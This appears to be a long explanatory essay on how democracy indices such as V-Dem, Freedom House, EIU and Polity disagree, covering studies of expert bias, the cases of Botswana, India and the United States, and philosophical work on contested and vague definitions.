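Most of these scores depend on experts' judgement, and experts may see their own country differently from how foreigners do. Bush and Platas (2025), in *National Identity and Democracy Ratings*, tested this in Uganda. They chose Uganda because it holds competitive elections on terms that favour the president, so experts were likely to disagree about it. In 2019 they invited 220 Ugandan and foreign specialists in Ugandan politics to answer Freedom House's 25 questions, and 118 took part.

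On the 100-point scale, the Ugandan experts rated their country 10.5 points higher on average than the foreigners did, which is a large difference in practice. The foreigners' average was on the border between Not Free and Partly Free, while the Ugandans' was well inside Partly Free. An American aid programme requires at least 25 points for civil liberties, and Uganda got 26 from the foreigners and 34 from the Ugandans.

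National pride is one possible explanation, but it doesn't fit everything Bush and Platas found. The Ugandans followed more Ugandan news and knew more about the country's politics than the foreign experts did. They were also stricter about an imaginary country where a man planned to vote in a regular election for a party that wanted to change the government's policies. Ugandans rated that country's freedom at 2.5 out of 4 on average, and foreign experts rated it at 3.3. The two groups did not differ on the questions about Uganda's electoral process. Most of the gap in their ratings of Uganda came from civil liberties, particularly personal autonomy and individual rights. Bush and Platas take no position on which group was more accurate.

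The survey may overstate the problem for published ratings, because Freedom House analysts meet to challenge one another's scores, a step the survey lacked. The foreigners were also more often academics and leaned further left than the other group, but a gap remained, most consistently for civil liberties, after Bush and Platas adjusted for such differences.

Bush and Platas then looked at nearly 2,300 of V-Dem's experts in 180 countries. On 71 questions that call for judgement, experts rating their own country were significantly more positive than foreigners on 60% and more negative on 20%, with no significant difference on the rest. On elections, they were more positive on 11 of 12 questions. These counts include every statistically significant difference, however small. When V-Dem asked its experts for a single overall score, those rating their own country gave about 7 points more out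 of 100, but the gap disappeared once Bush and Platas compared only experts rating the same country. Experts from rich countries tended to rate their own governments higher than foreigners did, while experts from poor countries tended to rate theirs slightly lower, so Uganda may be unusual.

A ten-point gap could lead two panels of competent experts to put a country like Uganda in different classes. But it would not make Uganda an electoral democracy under Freedom House's rule, which requires a score of at least 50. The published figures imply averages of roughly 34 from the foreigners and 44 from the Ugandans.

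### The dispute over global decline

A bias that differs between experts partly cancels out when a project uses several of them. A bias that all experts share does not, and it would be especially misleading if it grew over time. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, argue that this may have happened. Average scores from V-Dem and Freedom House declined modestly in the decade before they wrote, and many people concluded that democracy was in retreat worldwide. But a change in the average can come from two places:

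Change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

Constant news about threats to democracy could make experts everywhere a little stricter, and scores would then fall even if governments behaved as before. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for experts who are harsher than their colleagues, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, accept that the model would probably miss it if all of a country's experts became stricter together.

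To avoid this problem, Little and Meng looked at facts that need little judgement to record. Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and the winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders who had reached their term limit seriously tried to evade it in 60 of 234 cases, with no clear trend. The evidence on the press was mixed, with more journalists in jail but fewer murdered. Little and Meng's index, which averages twelve indicators of elections and limits on leaders, did not fall as the experts' scores did.

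They argue that biased experts probably explain some of the gap between the two kinds of evidence, but that leaders may also have switched to subtler methods that such indicators miss. They agree that some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, really have become less democratic.

Knutsen and colleagues object that the index measures democracy badly. China got a perfect score of 1.00 for every year from 1982 to 2017, because only four of the twelve indicators were available for it and all four are easy to satisfy. Turkey scored highest in 1980, the year its army seized power. Little and Meng had warned against using the index for single countries. Random errors in country scores can cancel out in a world average, but systematic errors do not. Knutsen and colleagues found that data were more often missing for countries whose V-Dem scores were falling, which would make a decline harder to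 see. Ambitious autocrats also have an incentive to avoid the abuses that are easiest to count.

Recording facts takes some judgement too. In a sample of cases from one of the election datasets that Little and Meng used, two coders gave the same answer 83% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time on the question they agreed on least.

Knutsen and colleagues also looked for signs of growing pessimism in V-Dem's own data. General pessimism should lower scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Declines were more common in freedom of expression and the treatment of civil society than in the conduct of elections. This is good evidence against a bias that affects all countries equally, but weaker evidence against one that operates mainly where the facts leave room for interpretation.

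Another of their tests is less convincing. V-Dem's experts can revise their old scores, and fewer than 1.4% of them did so for any of the relevant questions from 2019 onwards, and their revisions did not tend towards pessimism. But experts whose standards had risen might leave the old scores alone and mark each new year more harshly, which would produce the false decline that Little and Meng describe.

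In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether thinking about the global trend in democracy makes experts more pessimistic about the country they know best. They surveyed 334 of V-Dem's experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. A random half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their country, while the others rated their country first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), the average country rating was 0.31 in the first group and 0.35 in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant.

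The experts also rated the trend in their country's restaurants. The question about global democracy did significantly lower these ratings, from an average of 0.71 to 0.63. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts keep their specialist judgements separate from their mood. The data do not quite establish this, because the confidence interval for the effect on democracy ratings runs from a drop of 0.11 to a rise of 0.02, which includes a drop as large as the one for restaurants. One survey question also exposes experts to far less pessimism than ten years of headlines.

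Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with the ratings they had given, and found that experts who were gloomier about the world had recorded slightly worse trends in their own countries. In simulations using this relationship, a panel as pessimistic as the real one produced a typical change of −0.03 on the questions behind the liberal democracy index, on a scale from −1 to 1, while an equally optimistic panel produced 0.04. The researchers reasonably call this small, and it would hardly affect any one country's classification. But the average change these experts recorded was also only −0.03. If pessimism lowered their ratings, it could account for much of the average decline. It may equally be that watching their own country decline made them pessimistic about the world.

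Other responses have narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used observable facts to predict the existing indices' scores. The decline they found began later and was milder than in some of the original indices, and Freedom House's scores fitted the observable facts particularly poorly. Gerring also co-wrote the V-Dem reply, so this partial support for Little and Meng comes from someone with no obvious reason to favour them. Replying for Freedom House in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), Gorokhovskaia argues that the trends differ because its scores cover civil liberties as well as elections.

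In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng point out that none of the replies directly tests the kind of bias they proposed. They also ask, reasonably, why leaders who have weakened their citizens' rights are not staying in power longer, and the replies do not settle this question. The evidence supports a modest worldwide decline in democracy better than a dramatic one, but it is unclear how much of even the modest decline is real.

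*Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* concludes that language models cannot easily replace human coders, because the models have attitudes of their own and researchers cannot know their strength or direction in advance.

### How large an error would change the answer?

Little and Meng's objection concerns trends in the world average. They say they are not accusing V-Dem or Freedom House of misclassifying particular countries. A chatbot should therefore be cautious when asked whether democracy is declining around the world, but their argument gives it no reason to hedge on whether North Korea is a democracy.

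The disagreements found in the Uganda survey and between projects are large enough to change whether a country near the threshold counts as a democracy, but not a country far below it. Paldam converted V-Dem's electoral index to Polity's scale of −10 to 10 and estimated from the differences that a country's score is uncertain by almost three points. Three points could move a country from 4 to 7, past Polity's threshold of 6, but could not move a country at −8 past it. China scored 0.10 on V-Dem's scale in 1989, which was 0.4 below the usual threshold for democracy. That distance is about four times the gap between Ugandan and foreign experts, as a share of the scale.

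An error that large is conceivable if experts everywhere shared a strong prejudice against some kinds of government. In the clearest cases, though, the classification hardly depends on experts. If each district has only one candidate, anyone can see from the ballot paper that the election offers no choice. Comparing the measures cannot test the assumption they all share, that a democracy must have contested elections.

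## Which countries get different answers, and why?

Researchers who measure democracy have disagreed about Botswana, India and the United States, for different reasons in each case. For Botswana, a crucial piece of evidence was missing until 2024. India's classification depends largely on how a measure combines its scores and where it sets the cutoff for democracy. People who disagree about the United States today are often answering different questions, and when it became a democracy depends on who must be able to vote for a country to count as one.

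The table below gives the latest verdicts, including two on the United States that don't come from yearly classifications. Polity no longer publishes annual updates, so its entry is a statement quoted in Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy*. The other comes from surveys in which political scientists at American universities rate American democracy from 0 to 100, such as those in Bright Line Watch's *The Persistence of Diminished Democracy in a Second Trump Presidency* (2026). Their ratings have stayed between the low 50s and 60 during Donald Trump's second term, according to American Values' *US Democracy Is Backsliding, 3 Separate Reports Say*.

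| Country | Measure | Latest verdict | Year assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botswana | Cheibub and colleagues | Dictatorship, flagged as a possible mistake | Published 2009 |
| Botswana | Nord and colleagues | Electoral democracy (0.66 out of 1 on V-Dem's electoral index) | 2025 |
| Botswana | EIU | At least a flawed democracy (above 7.16 out of 10) | 2025 |
| India | Nord and colleagues | Electoral autocracy (0.38) | 2025 |
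| India | Freedom House | Partly Free (62 out of 100) | 2025 |
| India | EIU | Flawed democracy (6.96) | 2025 |
| United States | Nord and colleagues | Electoral democracy, possibly still liberal (0.74) | 2025 |
| United States | Freedom House | Free (81) | 2025 |
| United States | EIU | Flawed democracy (7.65) | 2025 |
| United States | Polity | "No longer considered a democracy" | 2025 |
| United States | Bright Line Watch | Low 50s to 60 out of 100, with no classes | 2025–26 |

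### Botswana before and after 2024

The Botswana Democratic Party won every election for nearly six decades, then lost in 2024 and handed over power peacefully. In 2009, Cheibub and colleagues had classified Botswana as a dictatorship because it failed their alternation rule, which requires power to have changed hands under the electoral rules that brought the incumbent to office. Nord and colleagues count more than 50 years of democracy there.

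The rule exists because a researcher who won't rely on anyone's judgement cannot tell whether a dominant party would accept defeat until it loses an election. The researcher must therefore risk either excluding parties that are simply popular or including governments that would never leave office. Cheibub and colleagues preferred to exclude some popular parties, and they flagged the doubtful cases.

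V-Dem asks experts about things they can observe before a ruling party loses an election, such as whether the election authority is independent and whether journalists can criticise the government. This gives an answer decades earlier than waiting for a loss would, but the answer's accuracy depends on the experts' judgement.

The two teams' definitions cannot explain why they disagreed about Botswana. Both require that the ruling party could lose, and V-Dem's electoral index also requires freedoms that Cheibub and colleagues leave out, so a difference in definitions would have made V-Dem the stricter of the two, when it was in fact the more lenient. A chatbot asked about Botswana in 2020 should therefore have explained that nobody had yet seen the ruling party lose, instead of giving the stock reply that the dispute was about definitions.

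The 2024 election showed that Botswana's ruling party would give up power if it lost. When Japan's ruling party lost in 1993 and stepped aside, Cheibub and colleagues counted Japan as a democracy back to 1955. The same reasoning would make Botswana a democracy for as long as it has had its present electoral rules, and would remove the flag marking its classification as uncertain. Its label for 1985, for example, could change from dictatorship to democracy even though nobody had learned anything new about that year.

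This is a weak point in the rule, because giving all these years the same label cannot reflect changes in a party's behaviour. A party that accepted defeat in 2024 might not have done so forty years earlier, and its behaviour may also have varied more recently. Nord and colleagues moved Botswana down from liberal to electoral democracy in 2021, after a period of decline, and report that its elections have since become freer and fairer.

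Whether Botswana counts as a democracy no longer depends on the measure. Its electoral score of 0.66 is about two and a half standard deviations above V-Dem's usual threshold of 0.5. The Common Sense reports that EIU scored it above South Africa, whose 7.16 is well inside the range for flawed democracies. Botswana still misses V-Dem's class of liberal democracies, which requires more than 0.8 for civil liberties and checks on the executive, where Botswana has 0.76.

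### India

EIU calls India a flawed democracy, even though it has the broadest definition of democracy and broad definitions are usually harder to satisfy. Nord and colleagues call India an electoral autocracy, using a narrower definition based mainly on elections and the freedoms that support them.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. EIU averages its scores for five categories, and India's 6.96 is almost a full point above the line of 6. Half of V-Dem's electoral index comes from multiplying five components together, which pulls middling scores down sharply. A country that scored 0.7 on every component would get:

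Index = ½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.08 = 0.43

So V-Dem would classify a country that scored 0.7 on every component as an autocracy. India's index is 0.38, which is what a country would get by scoring about 0.65 on each component. Comparing that 0.65 with the EIU's 6.96 out of 10 is rough, since the two teams score different things and India's component scores are probably uneven. But it suggests that the teams disagree less about conditions in India than the labels "flawed democracy" and "electoral autocracy" imply.

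India's classification also depends on the threshold. Its score is more than two and a half standard deviations below 0.5, so ordinary measurement error is unlikely to explain its classification at that threshold. But the score is almost exactly 0.39, the threshold that Kasuya and Mori found to match three fairly minimal measures best. It is well below 0.48, the best match for a version of the Boix measure that requires women to have the vote. These thresholds are approximate for today's data because V-Dem recalculates all its scores every year.

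India easily passes the four rules of Cheibub and colleagues. Voters elect the parliament that chooses the prime minister, many parties compete, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) lost power in 2004 and regained it in 2014. Nord and colleagues base their criticism mainly on things those rules leave out: less freedom of expression, less independent media, harassment of critical journalists, and attacks on civil society and the opposition. The choice of definition therefore helps explain why a minimal measure and V-Dem's differ on India, but it does little to explain why V-Dem and EIU disagree.

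The Indian government rejects the low ratings. When Freedom House downgraded India from Free to Partly Free in 2021, the government called the assessment misleading. It pointed out that parties opposed to the national government ran many states after winning elections held by an independent commission. In 2022, Sanjeev Sanyal, an economist on the prime minister's advisory council, and a colleague argued that Freedom House, EIU and V-Dem all relied on the opinions of a few unnamed experts and on subjective questions that do not suit every country.

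Opposition victories in state elections are good evidence against the claim that the opposition cannot win in India, and they would be enough for someone with a minimal definition of democracy. But they don't address the complaints about journalists and civil society, since an opposition party can win a state while the national government puts pressure on the press.

The criticism of the experts is partly right. Outsiders cannot check the judgement of people whose names they don't know, and V-Dem's index depends heavily on that judgement. But V-Dem combines several experts' ratings, and 61% of its experts worldwide were born in or live in the country they mainly rate. Bush and Platas found that experts from poorer countries tended to rate their own governments slightly lower than foreigners did, so an all-Indian panel would not necessarily rate India higher. India's score would have to rise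 by 0.12 to reach 0.5. As a share of the scale, that is slightly more than the gap between Ugandan and foreign experts in Bush and Platas's survey.

By all three measures, India has become less democratic. Its score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index has fallen by 0.31 since 2008, and its Freedom House total has also dropped. Its EIU score fell by 0.33 points in 2025, one of the largest falls that year, and EIU mentions electoral violence. EIU also ranks India's loss of civil liberties since 2011 as the sixth largest in the world. The three sources could share a bias, as Little and Meng warn, but an AI can still give a much firmer answer on whether Indian democracy has weakened than on whether India is a democracy.

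India's label also has a large effect on global figures. Nord and colleagues report that 74% of the world's people, about 6 billion, live in autocracies. Roughly 1.45 billion of them are Indians, so reclassifying India as a democracy would cut the share to about 56%. A careful reader can pick up the wrong label from the report because, in one passage, Nord and colleagues describe India as an electoral democracy since 2017, which contradicts their table of classifications and the rest of their text.

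### The United States in 2025 and 2026

Whether the United States is a democracy, whether it is a liberal democracy and whether it is becoming less democratic are three different questions. The evidence is strongest for a decline, so it makes sense to start there.

Nord and colleagues report that the United States' score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in a year, from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, and that its rank on that index fell from 20th to 51st out of 179 countries. Its score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell by only 12%, from 0.84 to 0.74, so "American democracy fell by 24%" is accurate only if the speaker names the index.

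The rank is imprecise because many countries have similar scores. V-Dem's low and high estimates for the United States are 0.51 and 0.62. If other countries' scores stayed the same, the low estimate would rank it around 63rd and the high one around 42nd. Even 42nd is far below 20th. Only 36 of the 25,464 country-years in V-Dem's data show a larger one-year drop in score. The largest, 0.49, was in the Netherlands in 1940.

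Congress's checks on the president weakened most. V-Dem's score for legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61, while the score for judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression dropped from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. Working backwards through V-Dem's formula shows that about half of the fall in the liberal index came from weaker checks and civil liberties. The other half came through the electoral index, which fell because it includes freedom of expression, even though V-Dem recorded almost no change in elections themselves.

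V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so its 2025 election scores still describe the vote of November 2024. This limited how far the country's overall score could fall, whatever happened to election administration during 2025.

Freedom House and EIU also found a decline, but a much smaller one. Freedom House lowered its score for the US from 84 to 81, the country's lowest since the 100-point scale began, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). EIU lowered its score from 7.85 to 7.65, and EIU (2026) ranks the country 34th in the world, down from 28th. As a share of each scale, the fall was 18% on V-Dem's liberal index, 3% at Freedom House and 2% at EIU. EIU credits the courts with limiting the damage. Someone who hears only V-Dem's figure will overestimate how much the three organisations agree on the speed of the decline.

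The indices also differ on some individual years. In Pew Research Center's compilation, Freedom House's score for the United States rose by a point in 2024, while V-Dem's liberal score fell by 0.04. All three scores are still well below their levels of twenty years ago.

Nord and colleagues moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy, a class it had not been in for more than 50 years. The new label is less certain than the decline. They note that the country might still be a liberal democracy, because its score for civil liberties and checks on the executive is 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the threshold is 0.8. The label can also be misleading about how countries compare. Canada is classed as an electoral democracy, although it ranks 23rd on the liberal index, above Japan and Iceland, which are both liberal democracies. Canada scores 0.87 for civil liberties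 and checks on the executive, which is above the threshold, so it must have missed the higher class on one of the separate tests for law enforcement and access to justice.

Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators make a similar point in a commentary printed with the report. They call the breakpoints between classes arbitrary and object to some of the report's "inflated language". But they do not dispute the American decline, which they call the big story of the year. Freedom House and EIU have no class called "liberal democracy", so the claim that the United States has stopped being one rests on V-Dem alone and should be attributed to it.

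Most measures still clearly classify the country as a democracy. Its electoral score is nearly five standard deviations above V-Dem's usual threshold. Freedom House rates it Free, and EIU would be surprised if it fell as far as a hybrid regime. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) accepts that the country kept free and fair elections while losing its liberal features, but warns that a bill requiring new voters to provide documentary proof of citizenship could damage the elections too.

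Polity, by contrast, lowered the United States from its top score of 10 in 2015 to 5 in 2020, one point below its threshold for democracy. The country would still have counted as a democracy in 2020 with a threshold of 5, which Kasuya and Mori found to fit Polity best. In 2025, Polity went further and placed the United States at "the cusp of autocracy". Polity and V-Dem differ partly because they define democracy differently. Polity gives heavy weight to constraints on the chief executive, while V-Dem leaves most of them out of its electoral index and counts them towards liberal democracy. If Congress fails to check the president, the country can therefore lose its status as a democracy on Polity's scale but only its status as a liberal democracy on V-Dem's.

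Some scholars and former officials also go further than V-Dem. Nord and colleagues cite the Harvard political scientist Steven Levitsky, who says that the United States now has some type of authoritarianism. They also cite the Steady State, a group of former national security officials, which sees a move towards "competitive authoritarianism", where governments hold real elections but use the power of the state against their opponents. The Century Foundation's *Century's New Democracy Meter Shows America Took an Authoritarian Turn in 2025* takes a similar view, but adds that elections are still free. Much of the disagreement with V-Dem is therefore about what to call a country with free elections and an overbearing executive.

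In *U.S. could lose democracy status, says global watchdog* (2025), Staffan Lindberg, then head of V-Dem, warned that if things went on as they were, the United States would not score as a democracy in the next year's data, but it still did. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that by July 2026 experts saw some recovery from the low points of Trump's second term.

Critics who reject the low ratings tend to blame the raters. Liberty Nation's *Experts Say Democracy Is Eroding but Their Bias Is Showing* argues that Bright Line Watch leans left, and cites Little and Meng's work on pessimism among experts. The criticism is partly justified for Bright Line Watch, which asks for a single overall impression on a scale whose middle has no fixed meaning. It applies less to claims such as Nord and colleagues' that Congress has stopped acting as a check, because some of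 their evidence requires little judgement. In 2025, Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them on minor matters. He also dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies.

Polling the public instead would not remove the bias. Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2024 and in March 2026 whether their democracy was a good example for other countries. Between the two polls, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican. The share who said yes rose from 17% to 38% among Republicans and fell from 22% to 12% among Democrats.

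A more serious objection concerns values. Someone who believes an elected president should control the whole executive branch may think dismissing independent officials makes a country more democratic, because voters never chose those officials. This doctrine, the unitary executive theory, has supporters on the Supreme Court, though Nord and colleagues call it "fringe". A supporter could accept every fact about weaker checks on the president and still deny that democracy had declined. But the objection doesn't extend to pressure on the press, since voters need independent news to judge the president they elected.

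### When did the United States become a democracy?

Polity's verdict on the present is odd beside its verdict on the past. It now says that the United States is not a democracy, yet, because it ignores suffrage, it gives full marks to the country as it was in 1910. The date at which the country became a democracy depends almost entirely on what a definition requires here:

- With no suffrage requirement, contested elections are enough, and the country was a democracy for much of the nineteenth century.
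- If most adult men must have the vote, as Boix and colleagues require, it qualified before the Civil War. By 1860 nearly all white men could vote. Enslaved people made up about an eighth of the population, so the country could meet this requirement while denying the vote to every one of them.
- If the law must not exclude men because of their race, the earliest date is 1870, when the Fifteenth Amendment took effect.
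- If women must have the vote as well, the date is 1920, the year of the Nineteenth Amendment.
- If Black citizens in the South must be able to use their vote in practice, the date is 1965, when the Voting Rights Act gave the federal government the means to enforce it.

Nord and colleagues favour 1965 as the year the United States became a democracy, and argue that shutting large parts of the population out of voting is incompatible with "any modern definition of democracy". That claim is too strong, because Boix and colleagues published a definition this century that allows a country to exclude all women. They chose it so that they would have enough early democracies to study, but someone who wants to know whether Americans governed themselves in 1910 doesn't have that reason to overlook half of the adults.

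A country that denies the vote to all women can still count as a democracy under V-Dem's formula, depending on its other scores, because suffrage is only one of five components. Such a country would have a suffrage score of 0.5. If it scores 0.9 on the other four components, its index is 0.59, which is above the usual threshold of 0.5 for a democracy. If it scores 0.8 on them, its index is 0.48, which is below the threshold. If women could vote, the two indices would be 0.78 and 0.62. The exclusion lowers the first index more, but moves only the second below the threshold.

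The suffrage component also depends on the legal right to vote, so it can miss people whom officials or mobs kept away from the polls. Between 1870 and 1965, Southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and violence to stop Black citizens from voting. Where those citizens still had the legal right to vote, their exclusion could lower V-Dem's index only through other components, such as clean elections.

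Nord and colleagues say that American democracy is back at its 1965 level. The liberal index is about as low as it was then, but, as they explain, for different reasons. In 1965 the main failings were in voting and civil rights, whereas in 2025 they were in Congress's control of the president and the freedom of the press. Someone who sees only the headline could think that Black Southerners had lost the vote again.

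## When does a disputed definition leave the answer settled?

Scholars have never agreed on a definition of democracy, and W. B. Gallie argued that they never will. His argument doesn't show that every claim of the form "X is a democracy" must stay open too, because people can disagree forever about what makes something a good example of its kind and still recognise a hopeless one.

### Gallie's champions

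In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, Gallie (1956) explained the idea with an invented sport. The teams play something like skittles, but without official judges or a points system, and the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others for height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters call their team the champions and try to convert everyone else. They have real arguments, and a brilliant performance can give a wavering supporter of another team a good reason to switch. But no general principle could settle the dispute, because the teams disagree about what counts as playing well.

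Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept:

1. The word credits someone with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can reasonably put those parts in different orders of importance.
4. Changing circumstances can alter the achievement in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others use the word differently, and defends its own use against theirs.
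6. All sides trace their use to a shared exemplar, an original model or tradition whose authority they accept.
7. Competition between them plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

Gallie's last two conditions rule out cases where people are merely confused because they use one name for two different things. He argues that the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers are disagreeing about the same game, because both learned by imitating the same original team and each claims to be carrying on that team's way of playing.

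Gallie's exemplar for democracy is a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, including the French Revolution. He names three features that people rank differently: the majority's power to choose and remove governments, every citizen's equal chance to reach political office, and continuous participation in political life at all levels. He admits that none of his examples fits all seven conditions perfectly. He also wonders whether the contest over "democracy" improves anything or merely inflames conflicts between nations.

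In his skittles example, Gallie concedes that a team presumably needs some minimum number of successes before anyone can say it plays well, and that nobody can bowl with speed alone, since every style has to give some weight to direction. The supporters can therefore argue for ever about which good team is best without taking seriously a team that has never hit a skittle. Gallie doesn't apply this point to governments. He discusses democracy as a broad political aspiration and sets aside questions such as "Can you call that democratic?", which are the kind people ask a chatbot. His paper therefore doesn't support the claim that nobody can say whether North Korea is a democracy.

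The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron complains that law reviews use Gallie's phrase "essentially contested" for any heated argument with no end in sight. He takes "essentially" to mean that people disagree about the core of the concept, not only its edges. They can still agree about its standard cases. Ronald Dworkin, also a legal philosopher, describes a group whose members agree on many examples of unfairness but hold different theories of what makes them unfair. They use the agreed examples to test the theories. Similarly, one person may think Norway is a democracy because its voters can dismiss the government, and another because its citizens are political equals.

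Other critics question how much of the dispute comes from the concept itself. Collier, Hidalgo and Maciuceanu (2006), in *Essentially contested concepts*, treat Gallie's conditions as criteria for assessing how contested a concept is, and apply them to democracy and the rule of law. On that approach, calling a word essentially contested is a claim that needs checking. *What Do We Mean by Democracy* (2018) traces the contest over democracy to political practices rather than the concept. If that is right, a government that wants to be called democratic can start a dispute over the word without giving anyone a new reason to doubt the usual answer.

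### True under every definition

Philosophers who study vague words have worked out when a dispute about meaning doesn't affect whether a sentence is true. Their method, supervaluationism, began in the 1960s with Bas van Fraassen's work on names that refer to nothing. Fine (1975) applied it to vagueness in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*.

Fine illustrates vagueness with an invented use of the word "nice" for numbers. Every number above 15 is nice, every number below 13 is not, and the rule leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. Whether 14 is nice depends on where in that gap someone draws a line to complete the rule. But 20 is nice and 10 is not wherever the line goes, so we can answer questions about them without drawing it.

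Fine generalises this into a rule about truth:

- A sentence is true if it comes out true under every admissible way of making its words precise.
- It is false if it comes out false under every admissible way.
- Otherwise it is neither true nor false.

Fine's principle of non-pedantry is that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means". Similarly, a verdict is robust if it does not depend on which of the disputed definitions one uses.

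Suppose there are three admissible definitions of democracy. The minimal one requires elections for the national government that the ruling party could lose. The liberal one also requires a free press and freedom to organise. The inclusive one adds to the minimal definition only that every adult citizen may vote. Imagine four countries. Arvia meets all these requirements. Brell has real elections in which every adult may vote, but its government has closed most of the critical newspapers. Corland has real elections and a free press, but women cannot vote. In Dorn every adult votes, but the ballot lists only one candidate.

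| Country | Minimal | Liberal | Inclusive | Is it a democracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arvia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Settled: yes |
| Brell | Yes | No | Yes | Depends on the definition |
| Corland | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the definition |
| Dorn | No | No | No | Settled: no |

The definitions are equally disputed in all four rows, but the dispute affects the answer in only two. Someone who replies "It depends on the definition" about Dorn has mistaken a disagreement about what the word means for one about the country.

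Some claims about the countries in the middle are also settled. "At least one of Brell and Corland is a democracy" is true under every definition in the table, even though neither country is a democracy under all of them. Fine makes the same point with a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. Nobody can say that it is pink or that it is red, but it is certainly not both. Three of the four countries are democracies under the minimal definition and two are under each of the others, so it is settled that there are at least two democracies, but not that there are exactly two.

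Comparisons can also be settled. Reasonable measures of inequality rank societies differently, so the economist Amartya Sen proposed keeping the comparisons on which all the measures agree. The result is a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Here, Arvia ranks above the other three countries because it does at least as well as each of them under every definition and better under at least one. Brell and Corland both rank above Dorn for the same reason. Only Brell and Corland cannot be ranked against each other, since Corland does better under the liberal definition and Brell does better under the inclusive one. Five of the six comparisons are therefore settled, although half the countries have no settled label. A chatbot can say that Brell is more democratic than Dorn even if it cannot say whether Brell is a democracy.

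These results hold only if the speaker uses one definition at a time. Someone who judges Brell by its elections and Corland by its suffrage, then calls Brell more democratic, has changed the meaning of "democratic" halfway through the comparison.

Rival definitions of democracy are arguably more like the separate meanings of an ambiguous word than like the gap in Fine's rule about numbers. Fine thinks that a similar rule covers ambiguity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* reports the objection that truth under every reading shows only that a sentence would be true once somebody chose a reading. This hardly matters for someone answering a question, because a person who hears that Arvia is a democracy will have some definition in mind, and the sentence will be true on that definition.

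### Williamson's objection

The philosopher Timothy Williamson thinks supervaluationism is wrong about truth. Supervaluationists accept that Brell either is a democracy or is not, because that holds under each definition. But the sentence "Brell is a democracy" seems to be true exactly when Brell is a democracy, and its denial true exactly when Brell is not. If so, one of the two sentences must be true, and there is no longer a category of sentences that are neither true nor false. Williamson also points out that supervaluationists must give up some standard rules of inference, including proof by contradiction.

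Timothy Williamson's alternative is epistemicism, the view that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can locate. On this view, each person stops being a child on a precise day, but nobody can tell which, because the boundary depends on how millions of people use the word, in ways too complicated to trace. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe. Fine has also moved on from supervaluationism and now favours explaining vagueness in relation to a whole range of cases, not just one.

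The disagreement makes little difference to what a speaker should assert, though it matters for logic. Suppose epistemicism is right, and exactly one of the three definitions in the table is correct, though nobody can know which. All three count Arvia as a democracy, so anyone who knows this knows that Arvia is one. Nobody can know whether Brell is. People should assert only what they know, so an epistemicist and a supervaluationist would both give a plain answer about Arvia and Dorn. Both would hold back about Brell, the epistemicist because the answer can't be known and the supervaluationist because there isn't one.

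Declining to say whether Brell is a democracy is different from saying that it isn't one. "It isn't settled that Brell is a democracy, so Brell is not a democracy" is a bad argument on either theory. Meeting two of the three definitions also doesn't make Brell two-thirds likely to be a democracy. That figure would be meaningful only if each definition were equally likely to be correct, and a researcher could change it by publishing another definition much like an existing one.

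The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against finding indeterminacy too quickly. An anatomist can answer "Where does the tail of a snake begin?" by finding where the ribs stop, even though the question sounds unanswerable. Saying that a question has no definite answer gives people a reason to stop looking for one. If the question is whether a government is democratic, nobody may check how many candidates were on the ballot.

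### Taking the word away

When the definitions give different answers, it helps to know what the two sides still disagree about. Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and look for any disagreement that remains. For arguments over what something is, he has a variant he calls the subscript gambit, in which each side's definition gets its own label and the parties then discuss the labelled terms.

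In Chalmers's free will example, one philosopher says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants (freedom₁), and another says that it is the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices (freedom₂). If they still disagree about which of these moral responsibility requires, their dispute was real. If they agree on everything about freedom₁ and freedom₂, their dispute was only about the word "freedom".

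Two people arguing about whether Brell is a democracy could use "democracy₁" for a country with elections and "democracy₂" for a country with both elections and a free press. Both accept that Brell is a democracy₁ but not a democracy₂. They may still disagree about whether voters who read only pro-government newspapers can hold a government to account, and evidence bears on that. An answer that stopped at "It depends on the definition" would leave out this more useful question.

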